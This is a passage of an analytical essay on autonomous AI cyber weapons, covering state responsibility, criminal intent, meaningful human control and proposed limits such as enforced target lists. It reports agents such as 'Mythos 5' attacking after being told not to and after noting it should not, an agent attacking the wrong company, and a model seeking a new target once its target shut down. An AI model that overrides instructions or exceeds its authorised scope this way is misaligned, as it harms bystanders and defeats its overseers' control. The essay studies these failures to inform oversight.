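Sovereignty is the rule that a stray agent is most likely to break, but states disagree about how much harm that takes. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, so in its view A wronged C only if the accident amounted to intervention or force. France and Iran suggest that entering their systems without permission is a breach, whereas New Zealand says that not every intrusion is. Most states that accept the rule agree that physical damage breaks it, so the burned-out pumps weaken A's position under every view except Britain's.

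Intervention requires an intention to coerce. Schmitt gives the example of a state that steals vaccine research during a pandemic. The laboratories discover the theft and shut down to check their data, which delays the vaccine. The state has disrupted another country's response to the pandemic without trying to change it, so this isn't intervention. But a state need not intend the particular damage it causes. If A had sent the agent to force C to close its ports to B's ships, and the agent had hit the water supply instead, A would still have intervened unlawfully.

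Whether unintended harm can be a use of force is less settled. Haataja argues that intent isn't an element of the ban on force, because most states judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects. On this view, a learning version of Stuxnet that wrecked machinery in countries its makers never meant to attack could be a use of force against each of those countries. However, the International Court of Justice has said that armed force always involves some coercion, which could imply intent. States also don't always treat deadly accidents as uses of force. When a stray missile, probably from Ukraine's air defences, killed two people in Poland in November 2022, Poland called it an accident. The classification matters because a state that regards an accident as a use of force may believe it can respond with force.

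A might argue that its mistake was reasonable. Under the law of armed conflict, a reasonable mistake can excuse an attack on the wrong target, and the *Tallinn Manual* would also excuse a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence. But Schmitt thinks a reasonable mistake shouldn't excuse a breach of sovereignty, because C would then have to bear the loss from A's error. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the stronger its reason to bear the risk. This is persuasive on compensation, but a wrongful act may also entitle C to take countermeasures if A refuses to pay, so the accident could lead to a wider dispute.

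### When an agent's acts are the state's

C must also show that the act was A's. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own, and the armed forces are the clearest example. Article 7 extends this to officials who disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In 1929 an arbitral commission held Mexico responsible for soldiers who had tried to extort money from a French boarding-house keeper, taken him to their barracks and later killed him. The killing counted as official conduct because the soldiers had acted in uniform and used army premises.

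Autonomy makes almost no difference here. In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Haataja explains that a weapon's actions count as the state's if an official used it in an official capacity, however it then behaved. The officer in A launched the agent as part of the job, so everything it did is A's conduct, including what nobody foresaw. The answer might differ if the officer had secretly sent it to sabotage a competitor of the family business. Even then, C might trace the attack to the military's servers and reasonably assume it was official. A could not escape responsibility by making its software a legal person, an idea that a 2016 report to the European Parliament raised for robots, because a state also answers for entities it creates and controls.

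If A instead works through a private hacking group, Article 8 attributes the group's conduct to A only if the group acts on A's instructions or under A's direction or control of the particular operation. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the contra rebels' abuses were not American acts, even though the United States had given the rebels training, money, supplies and intelligence. By the same standard, A would not answer for everything a group did with an agent merely because A had supplied the agent.

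If A instructed the group to attack the depot, A also answers for unplanned harm that was incidental to the mission. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the example of a company's malware that is aimed at one country's industrial systems but spreads to another country. Haataja adds that harm caused by software will always be incidental in this sense, because a program can't act outside its programming.

That argument is weaker now, because an AI agent can disregard plain-language instructions even though it can't depart from its code. Mythos 5 sometimes did this when told not to attack. If A had forbidden the group to touch neutral networks and the agent ignored the order, A could argue that the harm went beyond the mission. A would probably lose, since the agent was still trying to reach the depot, but the outcome is less certain than Haataja suggests.

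### How much of the damage the state caused

Attribution doesn't determine how much of the damage A must pay for. Low pressure might let sewage into C's pipes, a hospital might close, and a factory might lose a month's orders. The legal researcher Nuno Marques, writing in 2026, separates two tests of causation. The test for factual causation is whether the harm would have happened without the act, and the test for legal causation is whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible.

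Marques would hold A responsible for any harm that was reasonably foreseeable when it launched the agent, including harm that an enemy causes with well-known tricks. If B's defenders had labelled the route to C's utility as a route to the depot, A would still be responsible, because deceiving an AI system is an obvious defence. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented trick might break the chain of causation.

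This test is narrower than Schmitt's, under which a state can breach sovereignty even through effects nobody could have foreseen. The difference now matters less for the attack itself, because after the 2026 test incidents A can hardly claim that an agent's attack on a bystander was unforeseeable. A could still make that claim about the factory's lost orders.

C may have more trouble with the evidence. The utility's records might contain only a login from the engineering company, and A may hold the only transcript of what the agent did, if one exists.

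### What a war crime requires

Under state responsibility, C can receive compensation, but nobody goes to prison. For that, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person committed a crime. The closest war crime in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. People who don't want a result can still meet this requirement if they know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court interpreted in the Katanga case as virtual certainty. Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

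The legal scholar Abhimanyu George Jain compares soldiers who differ in what they know and want when they launch a weapon. A soldier who knows that it will attack civilians, and wants it to, is guilty, while one who has no reason to doubt the weapon is innocent. The difficult case is a soldier who has some reason to expect an attack on civilians but isn't certain of it. That soldier may have behaved appallingly without the state of mind the statute requires. The officer in A is probably in this position.

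Jain answers this in part by noting that courts seldom have a confession, so they infer intent from conduct and circumstances. If someone stabs a person in the stomach, a court will presume an intention to kill unless the evidence suggests otherwise. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the 1994 shelling of a Sarajevo market was an intentional or reckless attack on civilians, because there was no military target nearby. A court could similarly infer what the officer must have known from the agent's test record, the precautions taken and the kind of network the agent was entering.

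Jain accepts that this helps only in extreme cases. Showing that the officer should have known isn't enough, and the officer can rebut the inference. If the officer had read that similar agents went outside their scope in a fifth of test runs, launching one into a shared network might well be reckless, but a 20% chance is far below virtual certainty.

Repeated launches complicate the question of responsibility. If each launch independently has a 5% chance of hitting a civilian system, the chance that at least one of 100 launches will do so is 99.4%. An officer who orders all 100 can be virtually certain that the campaign will hit something civilian. This probably does not amount to directing an attack at a civilian object, because no single launch is likely to hit one. Morally, though, it is hard to treat the resulting harm as bad luck.

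A prosecution over the water utility would be unlikely anyway. The International Criminal Court concentrates on grave, large-scale crimes, and a prosecutor would have to prove the officer's identity beyond reasonable doubt. Jain notes that courts often apply this standard loosely, and cites research in which juries convicted when they thought guilt was 50% to 75% likely. He doesn't recommend doing this. It would make convictions easier, but partly by convicting more innocent people.

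### A weapon as a subordinate

Commanders can be responsible for war crimes their subordinates commit, even if the commanders didn't intend them. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander must have had effective control over the forces, known or had reason to know of the crimes under a "should have known" standard, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, propose applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons by treating the weapon itself as the subordinate.

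They reason that soldiers and autonomous weapons both work within a system of command. A soldier who uses judgement to carry out an order is still a subordinate, so a weapon that chooses how to carry one out can be a subordinate too. Its commander would have to understand its limits, install important updates, question its reports and withdraw it after an error. If the weapon was about to commit a crime and nobody could reach it, the commander might even have to warn the enemy that the weapon was in their network.

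The lost connection is a problem for this theory. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that a commander who can't communicate with a weapon may lack effective control over it. The officer in A could then escape responsibility because of the same lost connection that made the launch so dangerous. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon without control over it, reliable predictions of its behaviour or adequate tests. That is right, but it places the fault in the officer's own decision to launch, so there is no longer any need to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

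The doctrine also presupposes human subordinates, as Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge, because commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes and a crime normally requires a guilty mind. They reply that a harmful act is enough. If a soldier with a mental impairment kills civilians and isn't criminally responsible, a commander who failed to prevent the killings can still be. This is plausible for killings, but it works badly for attacks on civilian objects. Hitting a civilian building through an honest and reasonable mistake isn't a crime, so the commander has no crime to answer for.

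Buchan and Tsagourias also suggest that a weapon could have knowledge in the legal sense, because it can recognise a target and predict the effect of an attack on it. This is less fanciful now that an AI agent has attacked a company even after noting that its users were real. But under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must interpret crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy, and comparing a program to a soldier is an analogy. It would be safer for legislators to create a separate offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon. National military law can already cover some of this conduct, as American military law does by punishing dereliction of duty.

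### The responsibility gap

A new offence would make it easier to punish the officer, but it wouldn't show that the officer deserved it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly take the blame. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, used a similar idea in 2007 to argue against autonomous weapons. Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

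1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it well enough.
2. The makers and users of an autonomous weapon cannot foresee or control its particular choices.
3. The weapon isn't to blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
4. So when the weapon wrongly kills someone, nobody is to blame.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.
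6. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow considers who might take the blame. Programmers who warned the army about the weapon's limits have passed the risk on to those who use it. Blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own decisions. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their officers' control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

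The second premise fits the water utility fairly well, since nobody in A could have predicted the agent's exact route to those pumps. The first premise is too demanding if it requires that kind of foresight. Drunk drivers don't know whom they will hit, but we blame them because they know they are endangering people. We can blame the officer for a reckless launch because the officer could have known that agents sometimes attack outsiders, and still launched one without a reliable link or a list of permitted machines.

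It is harder to blame anyone if A tested the agent thoroughly, confined it as well as possible and had good reason to think the risk was tiny. The harm would resemble an accident, like a burst tyre on a well-maintained lorry, except that the agent could have had evidence about what it was going to hit. It might have recorded in its notes that the pumps supplied a city. A human hacker who attacked them knowing that would be a criminal, but nobody in A would have done anything comparable. A responsibility gap of this kind seems possible, though much narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. It should also become rarer as armies learn how agents fail, because they will have fewer excuses for a launch that goes wrong.

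Even if nobody could be held responsible for the harm, the weapon wouldn't necessarily be wrong to use. Suppose an agent would kill two bystanders on average with nobody to blame, while an air raid on the same target would kill 20 and leave a general to blame. The people living nearby would have good reason to prefer the agent. Sparrow's argument is stronger when both options have similar expected harm.

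### Blame among many people

Engineers, testers, lawyers and officers all help to put an agent into use, so several of them may share the blame. Suppose five people each run a check that catches half of all dangerous errors, independently of the others. If all five do their checks, the share of errors that get through is

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

When five people each check for errors, one who skips the check, trusting the other four to do theirs, expects the share of errors that get through to rise only to about 6%. If all five reason this way and skip their checks, every error gets through, even though each omission looked small.

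Blaming only the officer who pressed the button in such a case would be unfair, but splitting the blame five ways might leave nobody with enough of it to justify a serious punishment. Jain doubts that criminal law is the right tool when harm results from poor training, flawed development or a whole army's misreading of the law. He would rely instead on the responsibility of the state or armed group that was fighting. That is sensible for compensation, but a state can act only through people, and some of them may still deserve to lose their commands.

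### Payment without fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict that their autonomous weapons cause, even if no individual was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer normally owes compensation. Courts in many countries already impose similar liability without fault for dangerous activities such as blasting. A 1972 treaty set an international precedent by making states liable without fault for damage that their space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

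C might gain little from liability without fault, because a breach of sovereignty already requires no fault. People in B could gain more, but only if the liability also covered reasonable mistakes that the law of armed conflict now excuses. If the agent had reasonably mistaken one of B's own water utilities for the depot, A might have broken no rule and owed them nothing.

The case for this kind of liability is strong. Victims wouldn't have to work out why an AI model attacked them, though they would still have to prove whose weapon it was. States would also have a financial reason to test and restrict their agents.

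Making states pay for all civilian harm could backfire if the rule applied only to autonomous weapons. Suppose an agent causes $1 million of civilian damage on average, and state A has to pay for all of it. A bombing raid on the same target causes $5 million of damage, but A has to pay for only a tenth of it because the rest is lawful. A then pays $500,000 for the raid, half as much as for the agent, which gives it a financial incentive to choose the raid even though the raid does five times the damage. States could remove this incentive by paying for civilian harm from all their weapons, but they would probably resist that even more strongly.

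A rich state might also treat compensation as a fee for using careless agents, so payment can't replace discipline or prosecution where someone was at fault. But compensation could make an honest inquiry more likely, because if A owes C the money whatever the inquiry finds, A has less reason to hide the officer's mistakes.

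## How much of an attack may be left to software

Compensation and punishment come after the harm, but states could prevent some of it by limiting how much of an attack they leave to software. Most proposals rely on the standard of "meaningful human control", which requires that people understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon well enough to answer for what it does. Supporters of the standard disagree about whether a person has to watch the attack as it happens.

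### Control without watching

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control, which Nayak and colleagues treat as the standard account. A system must track the relevant human reasons, meaning that it behaves differently when those reasons change. People must also be able to trace its actions to someone who understood its capabilities.

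A car's airbag meets both conditions, although it inflates within a few hundredths of a second without the driver's approval. It responds to a crash but not to a pothole, as drivers want, and the engineers responsible for it know how it works. People could control an attack too fast for them to follow in the same way, but only if they do all the work of controlling it before launch. The software has to respond to anything that would have made the commander stop, such as evidence that a pump supplies a city. An officer also has to know how the weapon behaves in networks like the target's and accept responsibility on that basis.

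Testers can check whether an agent adjusts its behavior to the relevant facts, and the agents in the 2026 break-ins often failed to do so. Mythos 5 hardly changed what it did when it had evidence that its target was real. Opus 4.7 responded much more reliably to its operator's orders than to the facts that would have led a sensible person to give those orders.

Tracing is difficult when one person is responsible for many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. Those agents weren't weapons, but an officer with ninety agents in ninety foreign networks could formally accept responsibility for all of them without understanding the situation any of them was in.

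Other accounts of meaningful control demand more. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for delegates to the UN talks in 2016, asked for deliberate human judgement over each engagement, with time to intervene. An attack that nobody can follow fails this test unless everything the software does counts as a single engagement. For example, an attack in which an agent disables 12 servers in a second could pass if it counts as one engagement, but would fail if it counts as twelve.

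### What delegation might gain

The strongest argument for delegating decisions to software is that defenders may need to act faster than people can. DefenseScoop reported in August 2026 on Project Griffin, a US Army pilot programme in which AI agents would read the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically, because analysts can't respond fast enough. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", and gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples.

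Attackers need speed less than defenders do because they choose when to start. Stuxnet waited almost 13 days after reaching its target machines before it began its sabotage. An attacker may have to hurry once a defender notices the intrusion, but can usually stop instead. The need for speed is therefore a much better reason to let software defend one's own network than to let it carry out an attack.

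Using software might also save lives. A commander who can shut down a radar remotely doesn't have to bomb the crew beside it, and Stuxnet disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges without an air raid. But this is mainly an argument for cyber weapons, and it supports autonomous ones only where people couldn't have steered the attack themselves. States may also use a cheap weapon more often. If an air raid kills 20 people and an agent doing the same job kills 0.5 on average, a state that launches the agent more than 40 times will, on average, kill more people than the one raid would have.

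A third claimed advantage of software is consistency, since it doesn't panic or take revenge. A short program that checks addresses against a list is consistent, but AI agents are much less so, and often behave differently when they repeat the same task. An agent that does behave consistently will also repeat its mistakes.

### What it might cost

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. This objection does not fit most cyber attacks well, because the software selects a pump or a server, not a person. But it becomes strong again if the software finds evidence that people will die and no human sees that evidence.

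Officers who delegate decisions to a computer may also come to treat it as the one that decided, and so feel less responsible for the result, an effect ethicists call a "moral buffer". This would undermine the tracing condition, because the chain of command would still lead to an officer, but that officer would have taken less care than someone who expected to answer for the attack.

Critics also worry that autonomous weapons will spread because they are cheap, and argue that using force against another state is a political decision that needs a government's judgement. The need for political judgement counts heavily against automatic counterstrikes in peacetime. It matters less in wartime, when a government has already decided to fight.

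Keeping a person involved is no guarantee either. People tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, especially when they don't understand how the computer works. Some critics of delegation therefore want operators to be properly trained and the amount of human control to vary with the setting, so that a sealed military network would need less than the open internet.

### Three places to draw the line

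Under the strictest form of human control, a person approves every action. This can be practical for attacks if the agent acts slowly enough. In a series of tests where runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the wrong company. One reviewer spending 30 seconds on each action would need 15 hours to approve them. But if an agent takes ten actions a second, reviewing one day's actions at 30 seconds each would take 300 days.

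A reviewer who has approved 1,000 harmless commands may not read the next one, so it would make more sense to ask for approval only at dangerous steps, such as entering another organisation's network or deleting something. If 20 of 1,800 commands were dangerous, the reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours. A separate program would have to pick out the dangerous steps, because an agent that has mistaken a stranger's network for its target's won't flag the mistake.

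In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that human approval helps well-meaning operators avoid accidents but doesn't stop malicious ones, who can approve the attack themselves. Approving an attack also requires a working link to the weapon, so a weapon that needs approval can't be used against targets with no outside connection.

The second option is to approve a bounded mission. A person sets the targets, the permitted tools, a limit on the harm the weapon may risk and a deadline, and the software decides the rest. The Pentagon has a similar category for physical weapons, "semi-autonomous", which covers weapons that attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

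Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* shows how such a boundary can blur. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation. The same problem arises when software moves. If administrators move the air-defence software to a new server overnight, an agent restricted to a fixed list of targets must abandon the attack. An agent allowed to follow the software is again working from a description, and may follow it onto a server that a hospital also uses.

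Happe and colleagues' analysis gives a good reason to prefer strict lists. They argue that AI agents differ from older hacking tools because nobody can say beforehand what the agent will do, how far its effects will reach or who will use it, all at once. When only one of these is unknown, limits on the others can compensate. An army controls who uses its weapons, at least until the code leaks. If it also fixes what the agent can reach, the agent's unpredictable behaviour matters much less.

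The third option is to ban autonomous attacks entirely. The great advantage of a ban is that nobody would have to estimate a failure rate, which planners lack. But it would rule out Stuxnet's carefully confined sabotage as well as NotPetya, and some targets could then be attacked only with bombs or by human saboteurs. A state could also evade the ban by having an officer click "approve" once for a whole campaign.

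A bounded mission is defensible when analysts have mapped the target and a separate program enforces the boundary. Without a good map, a person should approve each dangerous step. If the attacker has neither a map nor a link to the weapon, nobody can control it, and the attack shouldn't go ahead.

### An attempt to score control

Nayak and colleagues tried in October 2026 to quantify meaningful human control. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Their figures for Stuxnet are as follows.

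| Dimension | What earns full marks | Weight | Stuxnet's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has studied the weapon's behaviour in all the conditions of use | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Predict | The state can list the targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
| Override | An operator can abort at any moment | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.0870 |
| Time | Hours pass between seeing an action and being unable to undo it | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0350 |
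| Audit | A log of every action survives and outsiders can review it | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.4395, or about 0.44 |

They compare the total with a threshold that depends on the target. Let π be the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian, and let R be the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. The threshold is

(1 − 0.30) × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

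With π = 0.85 and R = 15, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.280 = 0.875. Stuxnet scores about half that. Nayak and colleagues score 11 real operations, and all fall below the threshold, from 0.19 for Industroyer2, an attack on Ukraine's grid that defenders stopped, to 0.66 for Volt Typhoon. An imaginary defensive system with public reviews, full logs and a kill switch scores 0.91, but even that system fails if the target is certainly civilian, because the threshold then rises to 0.98.

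Nayak and colleagues say the weights are illustrative, but the imaginary system would score higher overall than every real operation whatever the weights. It scores at least 0.85 on every dimension, and no real operation scores above 0.70 on any.

The threshold is a bigger problem. It has no legal standing, and no court has adopted a ratio of 15. The law doesn't express proportionality as a ratio, and there is no obvious reason why a ratio of advantage to harm should determine how easily an operator must be able to abort. The ratio also has little effect on the threshold, which rises only from 0.835 to 0.889 when R increases from 5 to 50.

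The choice of π affects the result far more. If π is 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.42 and Stuxnet's total passes. Nayak and colleagues also require a weapon to pass on each dimension separately, and Stuxnet would still fail on Override. But whether its total passes depends on whether its "target" was a uranium plant or any of the roughly 100,000 computers it infected, and the formula provides no way to decide between them.

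Some of the scores look doubtful too. Under the scoring guide, a weapon with no way to abort gets zero for Override. Nayak and colleagues write that NotPetya had no built-in abort, yet they give it 0.29, the same as Stuxnet, which could contact control servers and was set to stop spreading on a certain date. Where public reports lack information, they use the lower score. This favors their negative finding by pushing secret weapons further below the threshold, although they believe it does the reverse.

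Several of the operations may not belong in the sample, since control over an autonomous weapon can't be scored if people chose each step. Nayak and colleagues exclude the SolarWinds intrusions because investigators found that human operators carried them out. They include Volt Typhoon, although Microsoft's 2023 account also described intruders working at the keyboard.

As a check, Nayak and colleagues had three copies of a language model score the same cases using the guide and short summaries. The copies agreed closely, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorers would be, because copies of one model are likely to share errors. The copies scored every real operation lower than the paper did, giving none more than 0.37, and scored the imaginary system at 0.80 to 0.82, which is below the threshold. Nayak and colleagues accept that their one example of adequate control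 therefore did not pass this check.

The five dimensions would be more useful as a checklist than as a sum, because in a sum high scores on some dimensions can offset a low score on another. A weapon that scored 0.60 on Override and perfectly on the other four would total 0.88 and pass. A reviewer who required a minimum score on each dimension would catch this without needing weights or a combined threshold.

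### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army wants AI agents for its ECHOTRIBBLE programme that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, according to the contractor document that Biddle obtained. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds, from public records, that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work on systems that have no outside connection. In one example from the Army's slides, the software starts on a single laptop, looks for neighbouring machines and produces a version of itself to suit each one, whether an Apple device or a Windows computer.

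Companies submitted 65 proposals, and on 8 October 2026 the Army's cyber technology centre and its partner organisation chose one but did not name the company. The slides listed a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. There was still no contract in October, so that date had probably slipped.

Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* adds that the agents would send few reports and destroy themselves when they finished. This is a weak safeguard because an agent that never reached its target would keep running. It would not have stopped Anthropic's research model in one of the 2026 tests, when the target machine shut down and the model looked for a replacement on the internet.

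David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", partly because AI systems had knowingly attacked the wrong targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he isn't neutral, but the test records support his claim about wrong targets. The Army didn't answer questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

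Two months earlier, Lieutenant General Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, was more cautious. He said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* that people were still responsible for all risk and that the Army had not let any agent take risks on its own behalf. Both accounts can be true, since Eubank was describing current operations and ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan.

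The published requirements rule out approval of each action, because an agent inside a disconnected network can't ask for it. They do allow a bounded mission, if the Army builds in an enforced target list. But the combination of copying, lost contact and sparse reports is worrying, because it removes the means of stopping the weapon, gives people less time to notice an error and leaves little evidence afterwards.

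### The exception for cyberspace

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security notes that nobody has formally defined that phrase. In 2016, American diplomats said it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

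The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover cyber weapons. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the first version excluded them. That version called for rigorous testing to ensure that a weapon would end any engagement it couldn't complete in a set time, so this requirement didn't apply to cyber weapons either. The January 2023 version again excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The law of armed conflict and the duty to review new weapons still apply to them.

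Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive bans nothing and never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

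The text may have changed again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to rewrite it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, so the exclusion is still in force only if the Pentagon missed that deadline or kept the exclusion in the new text.

Nextgov linked the exemption to the need to respond quickly to computer threats. That is a reason to exempt software that defends the Pentagon's own networks, but not an agent that searches through someone else's. Ending the exemption for attack software would be a modest reform, since the review process already exists and the United States could make this change without waiting for a treaty.

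AI companies' terms of use are unlikely to limit how much of an attack is left to software. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

### Talks at the United Nations, and Europe's position

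States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, mostly under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on the principle that humans must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The UN's leadership later called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security judged that by July 2026 states had made modest progress but had not met the main goals, partly because they disagreed on definitions. An expert group's work was due to go to the treaty's review conference in November.

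The UN discusses cyber security in separate talks, where a working group finished in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum. Under a voluntary norm that government experts agreed in 2015, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure with cyber operations. The norm does not cover accidental damage, which autonomous weapons make more likely. A state whose agent shut down a foreign water supply by mistake could say that it had kept to the norm. The permanent forum could usefully add a duty to prevent such accidents, and states could agree on it without first defining an autonomous weapon.

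Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend that the European Union monitor AI agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. They point to an American export-control order in June 2026 that cut off two of Anthropic's most capable models for every customer. The order was temporary, but a government that relies on a foreign model for defence could lose access to it when it is needed. These recommendations would help potential victims notice and stop a stray agent, but would not limit what European states put into their own weapons.

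### Which limit prevents which accident

Unintended harm from these weapons has several causes, and no proposed limit addresses all of them.

| Limit | Cause of harm that it addresses | Harm that it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Target list that a separate program enforces | The agent takes a bystander for its target | Damage to people who depend on a listed machine |
| Expiry time | The agent carries on after losing contact, or after the facts have changed | Anything it does before the deadline |
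| Vote by the legislature | Commanders rush an untested weapon into use | Errors after launch |
| Ban on weapons that copy themselves | Spread that nobody can recall | Wrong targets that the agent reaches without copying itself |
| Ban on all autonomous attacks | Every error that software makes unsupervised | Human error, and attacks by anyone who ignores the ban |

Target restrictions deserve priority, because attacking the wrong organisation is the mistake that agents have actually made. The restrictions could also cover computers that carry a "digital emblem", an electronic version of the red cross that marks hospitals' computers. It is unclear whether autonomous software would recognise the emblem, and recognising it might not be enough. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when it had written in its working notes that it should not. The program that enforces the target list, rather than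 the AI model, should therefore check for the emblem. Attackers might also put the emblem on military computers, as soldiers have sometimes misused the red cross.

An expiry limit can count actions as well as hours. A cap of 1,000 actions would have ended the Opus 4.7 run well before the model found the wrong company. It might also have ended many successful attacks, so designers would need to test how many actions a normal mission takes. The limit must not depend on the agent's judgement that it has finished.

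Nayak and colleagues propose that a parliament must authorise the deployment of any autonomous cyber weapon whose permitted targets include civilian ones. This rule would miss most accidents. An agent ordered to disable a naval fuel depot has only a military target, so parliament would not vote on it, even though it might later shut down a city's water. A better rule would require approval based on what the weapon can reach, such as any network that civilians share. Legislators could then ask for the test results in a closed session, which might discourage a rushed launch.

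Nayak and colleagues also draft a treaty clause that makes a state responsible for harm its weapon causes within the limits of its authorisation. The state could avoid responsibility if the weapon had scored above the threshold and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The clause would give victims the least protection against accidents, which they have most reason to fear, because a stray agent has by definition gone outside its authorisation. Existing law on sovereignty, which requires no fault, already protects them better.

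The proposal on weapons reviews is stronger. A panel with at least one independent AI expert and one specialist in the law of armed conflict would examine each weapon, and the state would deposit the findings with the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon becoming ready for use. An outside expert might notice that the tests had used only isolated military networks. States would probably resist handing over the details, but they could start by submitting a summary of how they tested the weapon and what limits they built in.

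Defining what a ban covers is difficult, and it has to be done before the inspections that worry Dubber and Lazar can begin. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states to control exports of sensitive technology, added software for breaking into computers to its list. Happe and colleagues recount that security researchers and companies objected because the wording also hindered their work, such as sharing information about flaws across borders. The United States declined to apply the rule as written, and the members narrowed it. A ban on autonomous attack software could likewise hinder defenders, who use similar agents to test their own networks.

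Criminals would ignore a ban. Happe and colleagues report that the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI model dates to July 2026.

A narrower ban on attack software that copies itself without an enforced limit would be easier to define. Violations would also be easier to identify afterward, because such software leaves copies on bystanders' machines, where security firms can study them, which is how outsiders learned what Stuxnet was built to do. Such a ban wouldn't have stopped a state willing to accept wide damage, as NotPetya's makers evidently were, but it would have made their conduct a clear violation without requiring proof of intent.
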